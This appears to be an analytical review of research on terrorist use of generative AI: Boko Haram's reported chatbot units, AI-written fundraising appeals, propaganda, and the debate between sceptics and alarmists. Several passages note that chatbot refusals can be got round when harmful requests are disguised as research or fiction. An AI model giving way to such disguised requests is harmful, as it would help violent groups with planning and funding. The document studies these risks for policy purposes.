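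Blazakis also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for material to publicise Hamas's financial needs and, supposedly for a novel, for help laundering drug money. All three refused both requests. Blazakis calls this only modest reassurance, because a real fundraiser would pose as a charity and not mention Hamas. The novel was a more realistic disguise, but six refusals are too few to show that disguises don't work. In Tech Against Terrorism's much larger benchmark, requests labelled as research succeeded more than twice as often as openly harmful ones.

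Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to help terrorist finances mainly through fraud, such as fake charities and invented humanitarian appeals. They add that terrorist groups are generally worse at fraud than criminals who care only about money. That is a reason to expect modest sums, but nobody has measured any.

The absence of cases is weaker evidence that groups have not used AI for fundraising than that they have not used it for cyberattacks. To document a fundraising case, an investigator would have to trace donations from a fake charity to a terrorist group and then show that AI wrote the appeal. Who wrote the appeal rarely matters to a prosecutor, since funding terrorism is a crime either way. A group could have been using a chatbot to write its appeals since 2023 without this appearing in any court record.

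Blazakis argues that AI removes the cost that once limited propaganda, and that cheaper persuasion should bring in more money. This holds only if the main obstacle to raising money was writing appeals, rather than finding sympathetic donors or moving money past the banks.

### The sceptics' argument

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin make the fullest case that the danger is overstated. They use the idea of an affordance, which is something a tool lets its user do, whether or not its maker intended it. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found its own use for a Swiss pocket timer made to remind motorists about parking meters. Terrorists have often got more from cheap objects like it than from advanced technology.

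The paper reduces two earlier checklists of what makes a technology attractive to violent people, 19 characteristics in all, to three questions: what the tool can do for terrorists, how easily they can get and use it, and what they achieve with it. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested either checklist.

On the first question, they accept that AI speeds up propaganda and research on targets. But terrorists could already study targets from a laptop using public information, and chatbots still invent facts. They write that a chatbot could conceivably radicalise people, but that nobody has shown how to automate a process that depends so much on human relationships.

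Chatbots are free or cheap and easy to use, but they are not equally available everywhere. Chad and Mozambique both face severe terrorist threats, yet in 2025 only 13 percent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 percent in Mozambique used the internet.

On the third, they are most doubtful about persuasion, and ask whether adding terrorist slop to all the other slop will make much difference. People resist messages that conflict with their beliefs and ignore most of what they see. AI also lets everyone else publish more, so a terrorist's post competes with far more material.

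They also argue from history. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to demonstrate a serious capability. Fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the British government's case for invading Iraq in 2003. Fear of terrorist hackers came next, while terrorists were using knives and vehicles.

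The paper warns that money and attention spent on imagined AI attacks cannot go to other work, and suggests that AI misuse by hostile states and organised criminals may deserve more of both. It also warns that repetition can increase public alarm, because people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and that governments may eventually act on such claims.

Anthropic's September cases support the first warning, since spies and criminals did most of the known damage. The way people have retold the Nigerian interviews gives some support to the second. Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, who are careful about their own cases, write for ICCT that the research shows how easily terrorist groups can "bypass all guardrails", even though the former members interviewed had also described refusals.

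The historical argument is less convincing than it looks. It relies on two fears that came to nothing and mentions only in passing a forecast that came true, that attackers would livestream their violence. Three cases are too few to estimate how often warnings about terrorists and technology come true. Iraq is also an extreme comparison, since the invasion was a war and an unnecessary chatbot filter annoys some users. Mass surveillance would be a closer parallel, and Byman and Subrahmanian, who are not sceptics, also say that the misuse of AI in the name of counter-terrorism may be one of the greatest long-term dangers.

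### Does the sceptical case survive the findings of July?

Juelich's study describes fighters using publicly available commercial chatbots. This fits the view that terrorists choose cheap, ready-made tools, and does so better than any evidence available in May, two months before the study appeared. The study reports no AI-assisted cyberattack and no chemical or biological weapon, and it barely addresses the argument about persuasion.

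To explain why so few terrorists seemed to have taken up AI, Glazzard and colleagues cited an unpublished 2026 paper by Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism. Hegghammer observed that jihadists in particular did not appear to be using generative AI, and he attributed this to a lack of operational need. Accounts from former Boko Haram members contradict both points. If they are telling the truth, commanders had been learning to use generative AI since 2023 and had found many uses for it. Glazzard and colleagues did not depend on Hegghammer's observation, since they wrote elsewhere in the article that terrorists were undoubtedly using AI, but it made their low estimate of AI's importance easier to believe.

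Internet access figures also mean little for an organised group. Boko Haram's factions operate around Lake Chad, one of the least connected places in the world, but their AI units could ask questions on everyone's behalf, so a faction needed only one working connection. The share of a country's people who are online is, however, a fair guide to how many lone supporters can use a chatbot.

The central claim, that there is limited evidence of AI significantly improving what terrorists can do, was accurate in May. It now needs qualifying because the former Boko Haram members report improvements, though nobody has tested their accounts. The article's statement that terrorists' efforts with AI propaganda had "to date" been low-impact also warrants caution, because it quotes a paper from July 2024, before slop jihad and most of the known plots.

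Anthropic's Yemen case also challenges the sceptics' view. An article title listed in GNET's *Posts tagged with 'Artificial Intelligence'* in November 2026 describes the case as AI "bypassing the expertise barrier".

That is true of programming but not of rocketry, where the cell already had expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that on some military and intelligence tasks, models could do what only a few highly trained people could do before. Those tests show what is possible, but the sceptics can still say that no armed group is known to have fielded a weapon it could not have built without AI.

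### Disagreements about facts and about words

Much of this dispute is about words, as Daniel Byman's writing shows. He co-wrote the July CSIS brief, which forecasts only cumulative change. Introducing an article by Juelich in December, he said that Boko Haram had used AI to "make itself more deadly". The two statements are consistent, because a small improvement can still make a group deadlier. The brief also approvingly quotes Glazzard and colleagues on how often claims about terrorists and AI are based on worst cases.

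Greater efficiency can lead to more deaths, depending on what was holding the attacker back. Most lone plotters attack once, so saving one of them three weeks of reading makes no difference unless he would have lost interest or the police would have found him in that time. An insurgent faction attacks repeatedly. If it can manage 20 raids a year and AI saves a tenth of the labour on each, the same people could manage 22. The extra two raids would not count as a new capability, but villagers or soldiers would die in them. The time saved would matter much less if weapons or recruits were what limited the faction.

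The test by GAO investigators, in which chatbots quickly turned existing information into feasible plans, raises the same question. Glazzard and colleagues would probably call that efficiency, while Hadley, who counts saved time as uplift, would call it a danger, even if they agreed on every fact in the GAO's findings.

"New capability" is also ambiguous, because it can mean new to terrorism or new to the person using the tool. Glazzard and colleagues ask whether AI transforms terrorism as a whole, and by that standard a motorcycle jump or a smaller raiding party is not new. Byman and Subrahmanian put more weight on the individual. They think one of AI's main benefits to terrorists is that it lets less-trained people do what only experts could do before. They expect less capable terrorists to become modestly more competent, but they do not expect many more sophisticated attacks. Broekaert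 and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, take a position between the two. They think AI makes the more likely kinds of terrorism only moderately worse, but that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects over time.

Three disagreements would remain if everyone used the same vocabulary:

- How many organisations have taken up AI the way Boko Haram reportedly has. Juelich expects that other Islamic State branches have had similar training, while Tricia Bacon found al-Shabaab somewhat behind.
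- Whether AI has improved results. Answering this would mean comparing a faction's attacks before and after its training, and separating the effect of chatbots from that of drones and visiting experts.
- Whether small gains compound, as Broekaert and Clarke think they can, or run into some other limit, such as a shortage of recruits. Only several more years of data could answer this.

People also disagree about priorities, and better facts or clearer wording would not settle that. Ryan Brobst, for example, shares the sceptics' doubts about the focus on weapons of mass destruction but thinks AI is a serious help to ordinary terrorists. He used Juelich's findings to argue that companies neglect guns and bombs.

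Baele's chapter in *Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes two opposing assessments of extremists' use of AI, one of them alarming. He presents both as simplified types, and few of the writers discussed here fit either one.

### The answer depends on the actor

The writers disagree partly because they mean different people by "terrorists". Macdonald and Czerwinsky wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence* to address this problem. The VOX-Pol Institute and the Christchurch Call Foundation launched the report together (VOX-Pol, *Upcoming Webinar*, 2026). Macdonald and Czerwinsky describe two ways of studying the subject. One collects real cases, and the other starts from a tool's features and works out who might want them, which is roughly the sceptics' method. They wanted to combine the two by comparing actual use across their four categories of extremist.

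Their main finding about images and videos is that different groups can use the same AI ability for very different purposes, with different risks. Some jihadist supporters use interior-design generators to create pictures of luxurious rooms in which a television is showing a propaganda video. Others hide a leader's face inside a landscape, hoping that followers will recognise it and moderators will not. The extreme right uses similar software to show murderers as dancers or DJs. The jihadist pictures are meant to get known propaganda past a platform's filters, while the far-right ones make killing seem funny. A filter that looks for known propaganda might help with the first but not the second.

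The scorecard also hides differences between kinds of actors, because it gives each prediction a single verdict. Only the far right has a well-known chatbot site of its own, the best evidence of organised operational use comes from a jihadist insurgency, and the clearest records of individual plotters come from people who belonged to no organisation. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want safety work to match how each kind of actor uses AI. That seems sensible, although a company usually sees only an account and a question, and may not know what kind of person is asking.

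### Did forecasters look in the wrong place?

Juelich told AFP that terrorist groups had adopted AI "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought", according to eNCA. ASIS International reports that earlier evidence of terrorist use mainly concerned propaganda and recruitment, whereas Juelich found AI in use at every stage of military activity.

The UN bodies and Hall covered cyberattacks and violence as well as propaganda, but few researchers considered the simplest use, asking a chatbot for information. Glazzard and colleagues found that only one of the 28 studies in the systematic review of the subject dealt with how terrorists might benefit from easier access to information, and only in passing. Wells considered this use and expected the models' mistakes to cancel out much of the benefit. Boko Haram's units encountered such mistakes but kept using the models.

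Those who monitored extremists' posts saw mainly propaganda, which made a lack of visible planning look like a lack of planning.

Forecasters were also partly wrong about who would lead. Wells expected supporters to experiment with little direction from above. AI propaganda did develop that way, and the Islamic State's official media lagged far behind its followers. But in Nigeria, the former members said, the tools came from above.

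The sceptics' account of history suggests why this was hard to foresee. They conclude that terrorists adopt communication technology early, as they did with newspapers, television and social media, but are conservative about weapons. A chatbot does not fit neatly into either category, because people use it like a messaging app and Boko Haram used it to ask about weapons it already had.

The forecasts also treated AI almost entirely as a tool for terrorists. ICCT points to newer research on AI as a source of grievance, through lost jobs or isolation, and on AI companies' chief executives and data centres as targets. Wells had suspected that AI's main effect on terrorism would be indirect, but none of the eight predictions covers an attack on a data centre by someone who had not used AI.
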